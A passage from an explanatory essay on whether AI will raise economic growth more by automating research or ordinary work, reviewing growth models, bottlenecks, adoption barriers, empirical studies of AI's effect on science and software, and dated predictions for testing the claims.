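| Everything else, mostly more equipment and buildings per worker | 1.1 | Nearly three fifths |

The figure for government research is less direct than the others. Government pays for only about a quarter of American research, but the benefits may spread further. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated in 2023 that public research accounts for a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity, or 0.2 of the 0.8 points. Research of both kinds therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly a fifth.

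Erdil and Barnett compare what AI could add by doing research with what it could add by doing work of any kind. They estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, probably five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. On those figures, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52 per cent, while doubling all research would eventually raise it by about 9 per cent. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI has far more paid work to take over outside research. A company that makes a discovery usually captures only a small part of the benefit, because competitors copy it and customers pay less than it is worth to them. AI companies can therefore expect to earn more from ordinary work than from research.

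### Problems with the accounting

Doubling all labour takes many more AI workers than doubling research labour does. Suppose AI is scarce and can do only as much work, measured in wages, as today's researchers. If it all goes into research, it doubles research labour. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so on Erdil and Barnett's figures output eventually rises by about 6 per cent. If the same AI does ordinary work instead, it adds a twentieth to the workforce and output rises by 3 per cent. So while AI is scarce, society could gain more by using it for research, although the gains would take years to arrive. Once there is enough AI to expand the whole workforce, using it for ordinary work raises output more.

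The table also separates new equipment from invention, but firms often buy equipment because it has been newly invented, as farmers did with the combine harvester. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from a standard model that includes this effect. In that model, the long-run growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 0.6, the 0.4 points from research support about 0.67 points of growth in output per worker, which is about a third of the total instead of a fifth.

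Official estimates may also understate how much research contributes to total factor productivity, because statisticians can't easily trace a discovery to all the firms that benefit from it. Erdil and Barnett doubt that these untraced benefits are large enough for research to explain most of the growth in total factor productivity, since productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons. If research did explain all of that growth, it would account for about 70 per cent of the growth in output per worker by the same calculation, so the estimate of a fifth is near the bottom of a wide range.

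Their comparison with ordinary labour is better supported. Even though Bloom and colleagues assume that research drives all growth in total factor productivity, their estimates imply that 1 per cent more research raises output by only about 0.3 per cent, half the effect of 1 per cent more labour.

However, research could account for a larger share of growth in the future than it has in the past. It contributed 0.4 points a year when it depended on people who were expensive to train and employ. If AI made all research ten times as productive, the contribution would start at about 4 points, twice the total growth in the table, and then shrink as discoveries got harder. Erdil and Barnett answer that an AI able to do this could also do most other jobs, so ordinary labour would become cheap at the same time or earlier.

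Output figures also miss much of the value of medical discoveries. Suppose hospitals spend $10 billion a year on treating a disease, and a cheap vaccine then eliminates it. The hospitals' contribution to measured output falls, and the benefit to people who would have been ill isn't counted. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also warn that output may not fully capture what people gain from AI. This applies to ordinary automation too, since a free AI tutor adds little to measured output. But someone who hopes AI will cure diseases, as Amodei and Hassabis do, could accept every number in the table and still think research is the best use of AI.

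### Which work AI takes over first

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They looked at 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that only 6 could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Those 6 include writing papers and grant applications, but only one of the five most important tasks, which is setting standard doses and procedures. They also asked GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and concluded that much research involves physical work or complicated use of a computer.

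The count is only a rough guide to how much research AI can do. Three of the six reasoning tasks are teaching, advising doctors and conferring with health officials, which are not research. Some of the other eight tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, need a person or a robot in the laboratory. But the eight also include planning and directing studies, and AI has improved at long projects since 2025. For example, in Anthropic's study on supervising AI models, Claude agents designed every experiment, though people chose the problem.

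*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites a study that supports the opposite conclusion from the task count. Eloundou and colleagues compared 11 groups of occupations and found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. This finding is consistent with AI helping all scientists without replacing any, because exposure isn't the same as replacement.

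By late 2026 the order differed between fields. AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while shop assistants and estate agents still had most of their work to do. Both occupations are in Erdil and Barnett's essay or close to ones that are. In AI research, METR found that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled, mostly because of AI, though people still led the most important work. Laboratory science fits the prediction better, because AI can design a protein in days but people still have to run the trials.

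Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities had already begun by September 2026, but they listed fast automation across the economy among the things still needed for double-digit growth. At least in mathematics, this counts against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that science would speed up greatly only after AI had taken over many ordinary jobs. Their narrower prediction, that AI will do many ordinary jobs before it can do *all* of research, could still come true.

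### When people limit output

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens to growth when machines take over production, research or both. To see how their results for production arise, suppose a factory's product requires 64 tasks, and 64 people do one task each. No task can make up for a shortage of another. Machines are plentiful, but they can only do tasks that engineers have automated.

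- *Automation stops halfway.* Machines take over 32 tasks, so two people can work on each of the rest. Output doubles and then stops growing.
- *Automation continues.* Every 35 years, machines take over half of the tasks that people still do. Output doubles every 35 years, which is steady growth of 2 per cent a year. If it took 10 years instead of 35, growth would be 7 per cent.
- *Machines take over the last task.* People no longer limit output, and machines can build more machines. If they can double their number every five years, output grows by 15 per cent a year, and by more as the machines improve.

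In the last case, Aghion and colleagues show that continuing improvement keeps raising the growth rate. In the steady case, machines eventually do nearly everything, but in one simulation their owners receive only about a third of national income. The few tasks left to people are scarce and essential, so buyers spend most of their money on them.

Slow tasks can also take over an economy in which nothing new is automated. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks 10 per cent more productive every year, while the other half improves by 1 per cent. The two halves start out equal, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5:

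| Years from the start | Share of spending on the fast half | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 5.5 per cent a year |
| 25 | 11 per cent | 2.0 per cent a year |
| 50 | 1.4 per cent | 1.1 per cent a year |

After 50 years the fast half is more than 100 times as productive as it was, but its products are so cheap that improving them further hardly matters. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found the same pattern in computing. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent.

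They also calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at office work and other thinking jobs that earn a third of national income, with everything else unchanged. Output would rise by a little under a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. So the strength of the bottlenecks matters as much for ordinary automation as for research.

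Another of their results seems at first to support Erdil and Barnett. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity after 1950 if they had automated no new tasks from then on, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. This preliminary estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of when machines took over each task, and it drops to 57 per cent under the assumption of stronger bottlenecks.

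Someone had to invent the machines that automated ordinary work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines make it worthwhile to automate more work. The combine harvester, for example, was an invention that also automated farm work. When economists count the contributions of research and machinery separately, they divide the growth from harvesters between the two, though neither could have produced it alone.

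### Automating the work of invention

Research has the same kind of bottlenecks as the factory, but its output can make later research and production faster. If AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and the rest remain essential, research speeds up, and growth then drifts back towards its old rate as discoveries get harder. If AI keeps taking over more tasks, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer of them, so research effort keeps growing. The formula that Aghion and colleagues derive for this case amounts to:

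long-run rate of progress = (growth in researchers + growth in effort from automation) / β

Bloom and colleagues use β to measure how quickly research gets harder, and they estimate it at a little over 3 for the whole economy. If β is exactly 3, a research workforce growing by 4.5 per cent a year sustains progress of 1.5 per cent a year. If continuing automation adds another 4.5 per cent a year to research effort, progress doubles to 3 per cent a year, a lasting increase but not an explosion.

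An explosion becomes possible when machines do all of the research. Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains why with an imaginary staircase of technological progress, where each step takes twice as much inventing as the one before. If people do the inventing and their number doubles every century, each step takes a century. If robots do it, a richer economy can build more of them. Clancy supposes that each step lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors. Since the work only doubles, each step takes a fifth as long as the last: 100 years, then 20, then 4, then less than one.

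The result depends on the number of robots growing faster than the amount of work. If each step allowed only 1.5 times as many robots, the next step would take a third longer, and progress would slow even though machines did everything. Aghion and colleagues make the related point that AI may be better at searching for ideas, but it can't change which ideas there are to find.

Trammell and Korinek apply the estimates of Bloom and colleagues to this question. If AI automated research but people remained essential in production, the number of machine researchers would not grow fast enough to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, long-run growth in technology would rise only from about 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year. Technology could grow much faster for a time before that. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human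 brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

By contrast, Trammell and Korinek find that AI able to replace people throughout production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that broad automation is the more reliable way to get very fast growth. But Trammell and Korinek add that automated research could bring full automation of production sooner. It might also cause an explosion by itself, they argue, because companies can run many copies of their best AI researcher, and because the difficulty of making new discoveries has been rising much more slowly in chips and software than in other fields.

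*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on research. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors makes the model's growth explosive, and it reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the model, estimates that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. So AI could earn most of its revenue from ordinary work while automating a much smaller amount of research did more to raise future growth.

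Growth is far slower in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Nobody has yet measured how fast AI automates new tasks across the economy, so forecasts of explosive growth are hard to judge.

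### Permission, money and adoption

A new idea adds nothing to growth until somebody uses it, which may require a regulator's approval, an investor's money and a customer willing to change. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* bases this objection on Fort and colleagues' finding that firms were still getting plenty of patents from their research and that the patents still helped them grow. If the slowdown in growth wasn't caused by a shortage of ideas, using AI to produce more of them may not end it.

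EIG, an American policy research group, suggests several other causes. New methods may be spreading more slowly from the best firms to the rest. Slower growth in the labour force since the 1970s has reduced the rate at which people start companies. Large firms may also use political influence to keep competitors out. One study that EIG cites found that market leaders have more political connections than other firms and innovate less, though another found that federal regulation can't by itself explain why American business has become less dynamic. These explanations are plausible, but Fort and colleagues didn't test them, so it is unclear how much each one slows growth.

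Regulation could slow AI's effects, and according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), restrictions on AI could be enough to prevent a tenfold rise in the growth rate. But governments would generally have to cooperate worldwide for a long time, while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for breaking the agreement stayed high. Rules on a particular product are easier to maintain. For example, one country can delay a new drug within its own borders without other countries' agreement.

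Saving is another constraint, because robots, laboratories and power stations have to be funded before anyone can build them. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the growth rate depends on how saving responds. Trammell and Korinek, however, find that under common assumptions about how people save, saving wouldn't fall quickly enough in the long run to stop growth from accelerating, once machines can replace people in production and keep improving.

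Faster invention can even weaken the incentive to invent. A company that spends $1 billion on a new product may expect ten years of sales before a rival overtakes it. If AI helps the rival overtake it within a year, the company may never start. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which AI speeds up the first stage of each innovation but people must still complete the second. As innovations replace one another faster, the reward for the human stage shrinks, and growth can slow.

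Moll and Imas combine several of these barriers. They say they are not making a forecast, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even with an explosion in AI's capabilities, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. That would still be a major change, since growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles an economy in 15 years. They also point out that producers need customers, and that people may keep spending on things AI can't fully produce, such as services they want from another person.

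Most of these barriers apply to ordinary automation as well as to invention. A robot nurse needs approval, funding and willing patients, just as a new drug does. The barriers are therefore a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth from either. They are a weaker reason to expect more from ordinary automation than from research.

Erdil and Barnett's objection doesn't affect the useful-tool and general-tool claims, because research can become more productive in every field and still be a small part of the economy. A modest effect on output wouldn't refute the acceleration claim, which is about how fast technologies improve, though slow adoption would delay the benefits. Their task count is most relevant to the inventor claim, since it suggests that AI will take longer to do the whole research job than its skill at reasoning implies, but they expect AI to do it eventually. They mainly dispute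 a further claim, that faster invention will be the largest source of AI's economic value. They do expect AI to speed up science, chiefly by doing the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

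## Testing for faster progress across many technologies

Proofs, protein designs and METR's assessment of Anthropic each concern a single field. The acceleration claim is about most fields, so testing it requires the same measurements in many of them, including some where AI is of little use. Economists have methods for this and already have partial results.

### A test in six steps

A fair test would go in this order:

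1. *Choose the version of the claim.* If chemists find AI helpful, that supports the useful-tool claim, but the acceleration claim needs much more. The tester should also name a size, such as twice the old rate of progress.
2. *Choose fields that differ in how much they use AI.* Software and protein design use it heavily, while research on concrete may use it much less. The tester has to pick the fields before seeing their results, or the list will fill up with successes.
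3. *Fix the trend from before AI.* This means writing down how fast each field was improving and how fast it would probably have improved without AI. Deep learning was already spreading through the sciences in the 2010s, so a test of generative AI starts from a trend that includes older AI.
4. *Measure results.* Good measures include the cost of storing a kilowatt-hour, the yield of a hectare and the share of drugs that work in patients. Papers, patents and lines of code measure activity, and AI makes all three cheaper to produce.
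5. *Rule out other causes.* Subsidies for electric cars can speed up battery research, and quicker reviews can bring a drug forward, as they did for saquinavir.
6. *Check that the gain lasts and spreads.* The tester should measure again five or ten years later, in case the gain has worn off, and include fields that took up AI late.

The best test would randomly choose which laboratories get AI first. Toner-Rodgers claimed to describe a similar experiment in a paper that has been discredited. But METR has already found that many programmers refuse to work without AI, and scientists may soon refuse too, so most tests will have to compare fields as they are, without random assignment.

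### Comparing the changes in two groups

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers calculate how much progress sped up in fields that use AI heavily, then subtract the speed-up in fields that use it little. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

In an example with invented numbers, technologies in the heavy-use fields improve by 4 per cent a year in the five years before AI arrives, and those in the light-use fields by 3 per cent. In the five years afterwards, the rates are 6 and 3.5 per cent. The heavy-use fields gain 2 points and the light-use fields half a point, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 1.5 points a year. On this estimate, the heavy-use fields would have improved by 4.5 per cent a year without AI, so AI made their progress a third faster.

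This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The next table adds an earlier period, again with invented numbers:

| Yearly improvement | Ten to five years before AI | Last five years before AI | First five years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-use fields | 2 per cent | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Light-use fields | 2.5 per cent | 3 per cent | 3.5 per cent |

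The heavy users had also gained 2 points in the previous period, when nobody had AI, and the light users had gained half a point. The difference was already shifting by 1.5 points every five years, so AI may have contributed nothing. This is a realistic problem because a field that is speeding up attracts money, data and young researchers, which all help it adopt AI early.

The same problem affects studies of individuals. Programmers often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, when their output would have risen anyway. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each adopter with someone who was similarly active on the corresponding date. The paper checked that the two groups had moved in parallel over the preceding weeks, and it ran the same analysis on two coding tools without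 AI. Those tools seemed to have very small effects, as they should if the method works. Someone comparing whole fields could make a similar check by pretending that AI arrived in, say, 2005.

Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier, because by 2025 many programmers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it in private. If the comparison group also benefits from AI, the method underestimates the effect. Comparisons between fields have the same problem. A corn breeder would count as a light user of AI even if their statistical software had improved because its programmers used AI.

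Researchers who change fields cause the opposite error. Suppose enough of them move from light-use to heavy-use fields that progress falls by 1 point in the light-use fields and rises by 1 point in the heavy-use fields. The method would then show a gain of 2 points, even though average progress across two groups of equal size hasn't changed. Hill and Stein couldn't rule out such movement in their study of AlphaFold. The tester should therefore report the average across all the fields as well as the difference between them.

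### Counting the users

The evidence so far falls into four levels: whether researchers use AI, what they choose to study with it, whether more products come out, and whether the economy grows faster. Measures at the first levels are available within months but are only loosely connected with progress.

Baily and colleagues looked at the US patent office's index of AI patents, which began to climb in 2018, soon rose 50 per cent, and has stayed at that level since 2019. They connect the rise with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. But patents take about three years on average to go from application to grant, so inventors had probably applied for many of the patents issued in 2018 and 2019 before the Transformer existed. The index also counts inventions in AI itself, so it doesn't measure whether AI helped people invent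 other things, such as better batteries.

Their figures on what people ask AI are more relevant. Scientists make up 0.9 per cent of American workers, but 6.4 per cent of prompts to Anthropic's Claude were classed under scientific occupations, 7.1 times their share of the workforce. Only computing jobs and a group that covers the arts and media had a higher ratio.

Nobody checked who had typed the prompts, though. Anthropic sorted conversations by task, using an official list of what each occupation does, and divided each task's share equally among the occupations that perform it. A student's physics homework could therefore count as scientists' work. The tasks that Baily and colleagues judged most closely related to discovery made up only 0.9 per cent of all prompts, and nearly half of those prompts belonged to a category that also includes analysing business problems. About one prompt in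 2,500 involved designing research projects. The figures date from early 2025 and use has surely changed since, but they suggest that scientists were mostly using AI for the ordinary parts of their jobs.

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used job advertisements, since a company that wants to work with a new technology has to hire people who know it. They searched 202 million American advertisements from 2010 to 2019 for 21 much-discussed technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing and machine learning. Then they ranked the technologies on four measures:

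- how evenly the advertisements were spread across industries
- how many of them were for research jobs
- what share of them were for research jobs
- how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has an equal share and 1 if one industry has everything. Machine learning and a group of related skills, such as data science, consistently ranked at or near the top. The rankings also helped predict which technologies would spread through patents five years later, so they seem to measure something real.

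Hiring data is better evidence of breadth than a count of papers, because employers pay for the people they hire. Goldfarb and colleagues can say that machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than blockchain did, but they have no threshold above which a technology counts as one. They also point out that researchers can use a tool without improving it, as many do with microscopes. The rankings support the claim that machine learning is used as a general tool, but they don't show whether the newly hired researchers discovered anything extra.

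### What researchers choose to study

If AI draws scientists towards easy questions, they could publish more and discover less. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI-assisted research covers an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics. They used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far batches of papers spread out. The narrowing appeared in all six natural sciences they studied and in more than 70 per cent of the roughly 200 sub-fields.

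This figure compares AI-assisted papers with the rest. It doesn't measure how much AI has shrunk science as a whole, though people often quote it that way, and only 0.75 per cent of the 41 million papers used AI. Most of those used methods older than language models, so the results for language models are preliminary. The effect probably arises because scientists use AI where more data is available, and this cause is more worrying than the size of the effect. A topic's popularity and funding did not explain where they used it. Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI had about a third fewer junior scientists, which could matter in twenty years if fewer people learn to do research.

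Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more positive result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which studies over a million papers. They call a paper creative if it is new and widely cited, and they find that AI papers are 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity. Scientists who used existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted the AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new concepts. These findings are only associations, since inventive scientists may have been keener to try AI.

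The two studies are compatible. A hundred teams could each combine AI with their subject in a way that was new to the subject, and still all use the same few large datasets. For the claim that AI speeds up other technologies, this concentration matters more than the novelty, because a hundred good papers on one protein probably advance medicine less than a hundred spread over fifty proteins.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when AI chooses the topic. Tang and Yang gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea, which produced 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. Only 10.5 per cent contained a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4 per cent contained a new method. The ideas were also 7.5 per cent less varied than human papers, with mathematics as the only exception. This is evidence against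 the inventor claim, and it fits Hassabis's view that asking the right question is the hardest part of science.

The 10.5 per cent figure supports only limited conclusions, because the main results include no comparable figure for people, and many papers by people also apply a new method to an old question.

Four of the five models were also small, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the best. Unlike the small models' ideas, GPT-5.4's ideas were close to human papers that were cited about as often as real follow-up work. But they were even less varied than the small models' ideas. If that pattern holds for stronger models, they would produce more promising ideas but not a wider range of them.

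*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents an economic model in which AI fills gaps between known facts. In this model, moderately good AI makes research less ambitious, and only very good AI makes it more ambitious. The facts are like posts along a road. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a scientist without AI would plant the next post 6 miles beyond the last. If AI can bridge only 1 mile, the scientist ignores it. If it can bridge 4 miles, the scientist may stop at 4, because engineers and doctors can then use everything in between. If it can bridge 10 miles, the scientist does better by going further than 6.

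Bazzichi and colleagues find the opposite order in a model of competing firms. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms first attempt more radical inventions, then return to safer ones because rivals with the same AI would overtake a radical invention before it had paid for itself. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, describe an "AI trap", in which AI condenses existing knowledge so much that it filters out details researchers would later have needed. None of these models has been fitted to data on today's AI, but Gans's predictions differ from those of Bazzichi and colleagues. Repeating the measurements of Hao and colleagues every year would help to show which predictions are more accurate.

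*Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) makes the broadest case that AI could hold back scientific progress. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but progress hasn't kept pace, which the essay calls the production-progress paradox. AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to write. Each scientist may benefit from using it, but science as a whole may suffer because somebody has to read the extra papers and find their errors. This is a good reason not to measure progress by counting papers, but a weaker reason to predict that AI will slow science. AI can also check papers, as it did within hours for Masullo's draft proof, and a machine-checked proof adds no errors for others to find.

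### From code to products

Demirer and colleagues followed AI's effect from the first line of code to the finished product. Their estimates for programmers who adopted every type of AI tool are:

| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
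| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits, the main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by only 30 per cent. Software that completes a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40 per cent, and adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 per cent. Agents that work alone accounted for the rest of the increase in commits.

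The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, half the value that corresponds to Jones's median. If that figure applied to research, and AI did half the tasks infinitely well, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of about 2.5 times instead of 4 times.

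They also counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the stores, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest number of users.

This is the best available evidence on whether AI-assisted work turns into products, and it suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. But the programmers adopted their tools by the end of 2025, before the much stronger agents of 2026. The study covers only public code, so it misses software that companies write for themselves. Each release may also contain more than it used to. Total use is a demanding measure, because people have limited time to spend on their phones. Most new software isn't a new technology either, but software needs no laboratory or factory,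 so faster work should lead to faster output more easily there than in most other fields.

### The economy and the dynamo

At the broadest level, US productivity is growing at close to its usual pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, compared with average growth of about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022.

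One year's productivity figure can rule out only a very large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity growth in any one year typically differs from its long-run average by 1 percentage point. An average over *n* years then typically differs by about 1/√*n* points. A lasting rise of 2 points would be twice the typical deviation after one year of data, but a rise of 1 point would take four years to reach that threshold, and a rise of half a point would take sixteen. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that AI speeds up the development of other technologies, because using AI to answer customers' calls also raises output per hour.

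The history of electricity is also a reason for patience. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the slow gains from computers with those from electricity. Factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, a delay that Narayanan and Kapoor also stress in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most of the gain came from rearranging the factory floor, which often required a new building, and many owners sensibly waited until the old one wore out.

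Computers followed a similar course. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, and that productivity surged about fifty years later. An economist who judged electricity by the productivity figures of 1900, or computers by those of 1970, would have badly underestimated them. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with AI being as important as either.

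The productivity figures so far are equally compatible with AI being a disappointment, because a great technology whose effects have not yet appeared looks the same in them as one that will never have any. Goldfarb and colleagues judged most of the 21 technologies on their list unlikely to become general-purpose technologies, yet a supporter of any of them could have explained missing gains by pointing to the dynamo, which took decades to raise productivity. Unless supporters give a date by which the gains should appear, no result can count against a claim defended with this comparison.

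Sceptics also need to say when the gains should have arrived, because otherwise they can't be wrong either. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman objects to statements such as Hassabis's description of AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", and sees AI repeating the pattern of earlier technologies whose promised productivity gains were slow to arrive. AlphaFold's measured effects on other research are indeed far smaller than that phrase suggests, but the "yet" in the paper's title is as vague as "eventually".

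A reasonable time limit for the test depends on how long each field takes to develop and test something. In software, a year or two is enough. A drug whose design starts today may take twelve years to reach patients, though its phase 2 results should arrive much sooner. The dynamo's forty years are a poor guide to the pace of invention, because factory owners were slow to adopt motors that already existed. The acceleration claim is about how fast better batteries and drugs become available, which researchers can measure before most people buy them. Laboratories may have to reorganise around AI as factories did around motors, but that should take years rather than decades if AI is as powerful as its supporters say.

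### Predictions with dates

The table lists some predictions on which the two sides should disagree. The thresholds are judgement calls, and a result between them would favour neither side.

| Date | What to measure | If the acceleration claim is right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Releases by programmers who adopted the best agents of 2026, measured as Demirer and colleagues did | At least twice as many as without AI | Less than 50 per cent more |
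| End of 2028 | Share of AI research ideas with a new question, compared with human papers by judges who don't know which is which | At least equal to the human share | Less than half the human share |
| End of 2031 | Yearly improvement in 20 technologies chosen in advance, half of them in fields that use AI heavily | At least twice the rate of the 2010s in most of them | Within a quarter of the old rate in most of them |
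| End of 2031 | Average growth in US output per hour from 2027 to 2031 | Above 3 per cent a year | Below 2.5 per cent a year |
| End of 2032 | Phase 2 success rate of at least 100 drugs that AI helped to discover | 50 per cent or more | Below 40 per cent |

The row on research ideas mainly tests the inventor claim, since AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the questions. The drug trials need a large sample because, at the usual success rate of 33 per cent, chance alone can move the result for 100 drugs by about 9 points either way. For the 20 technologies, five years is long enough to see a difference, because improving by 5 per cent a year adds up to 28 per cent in that time, while 10 per cent a year adds up to 61 per cent.

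Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years is harder to date, because the period begins only once somebody has built what he calls powerful AI. Anyone who repeats the forecast should say when they think that has happened. Otherwise, they can excuse any year of slow progress by saying that powerful AI didn't exist yet.

Mixed results would also be useful. If most of the 20 technologies improved twice as fast while output per hour kept growing at about 2 per cent, believers in AI as a meta-technology would be right that it speeds up invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that people adopt inventions slowly. If productivity growth rose above 3 per cent while the technologies stayed on their old trends, the more likely explanation would be that AI had taken over ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett expect. If the rate of software releases had barely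 changed by the end of 2027, the kind of delay that held back the dynamo would not explain it, because programmers don't have to wait for a building to wear out before they can use AI.
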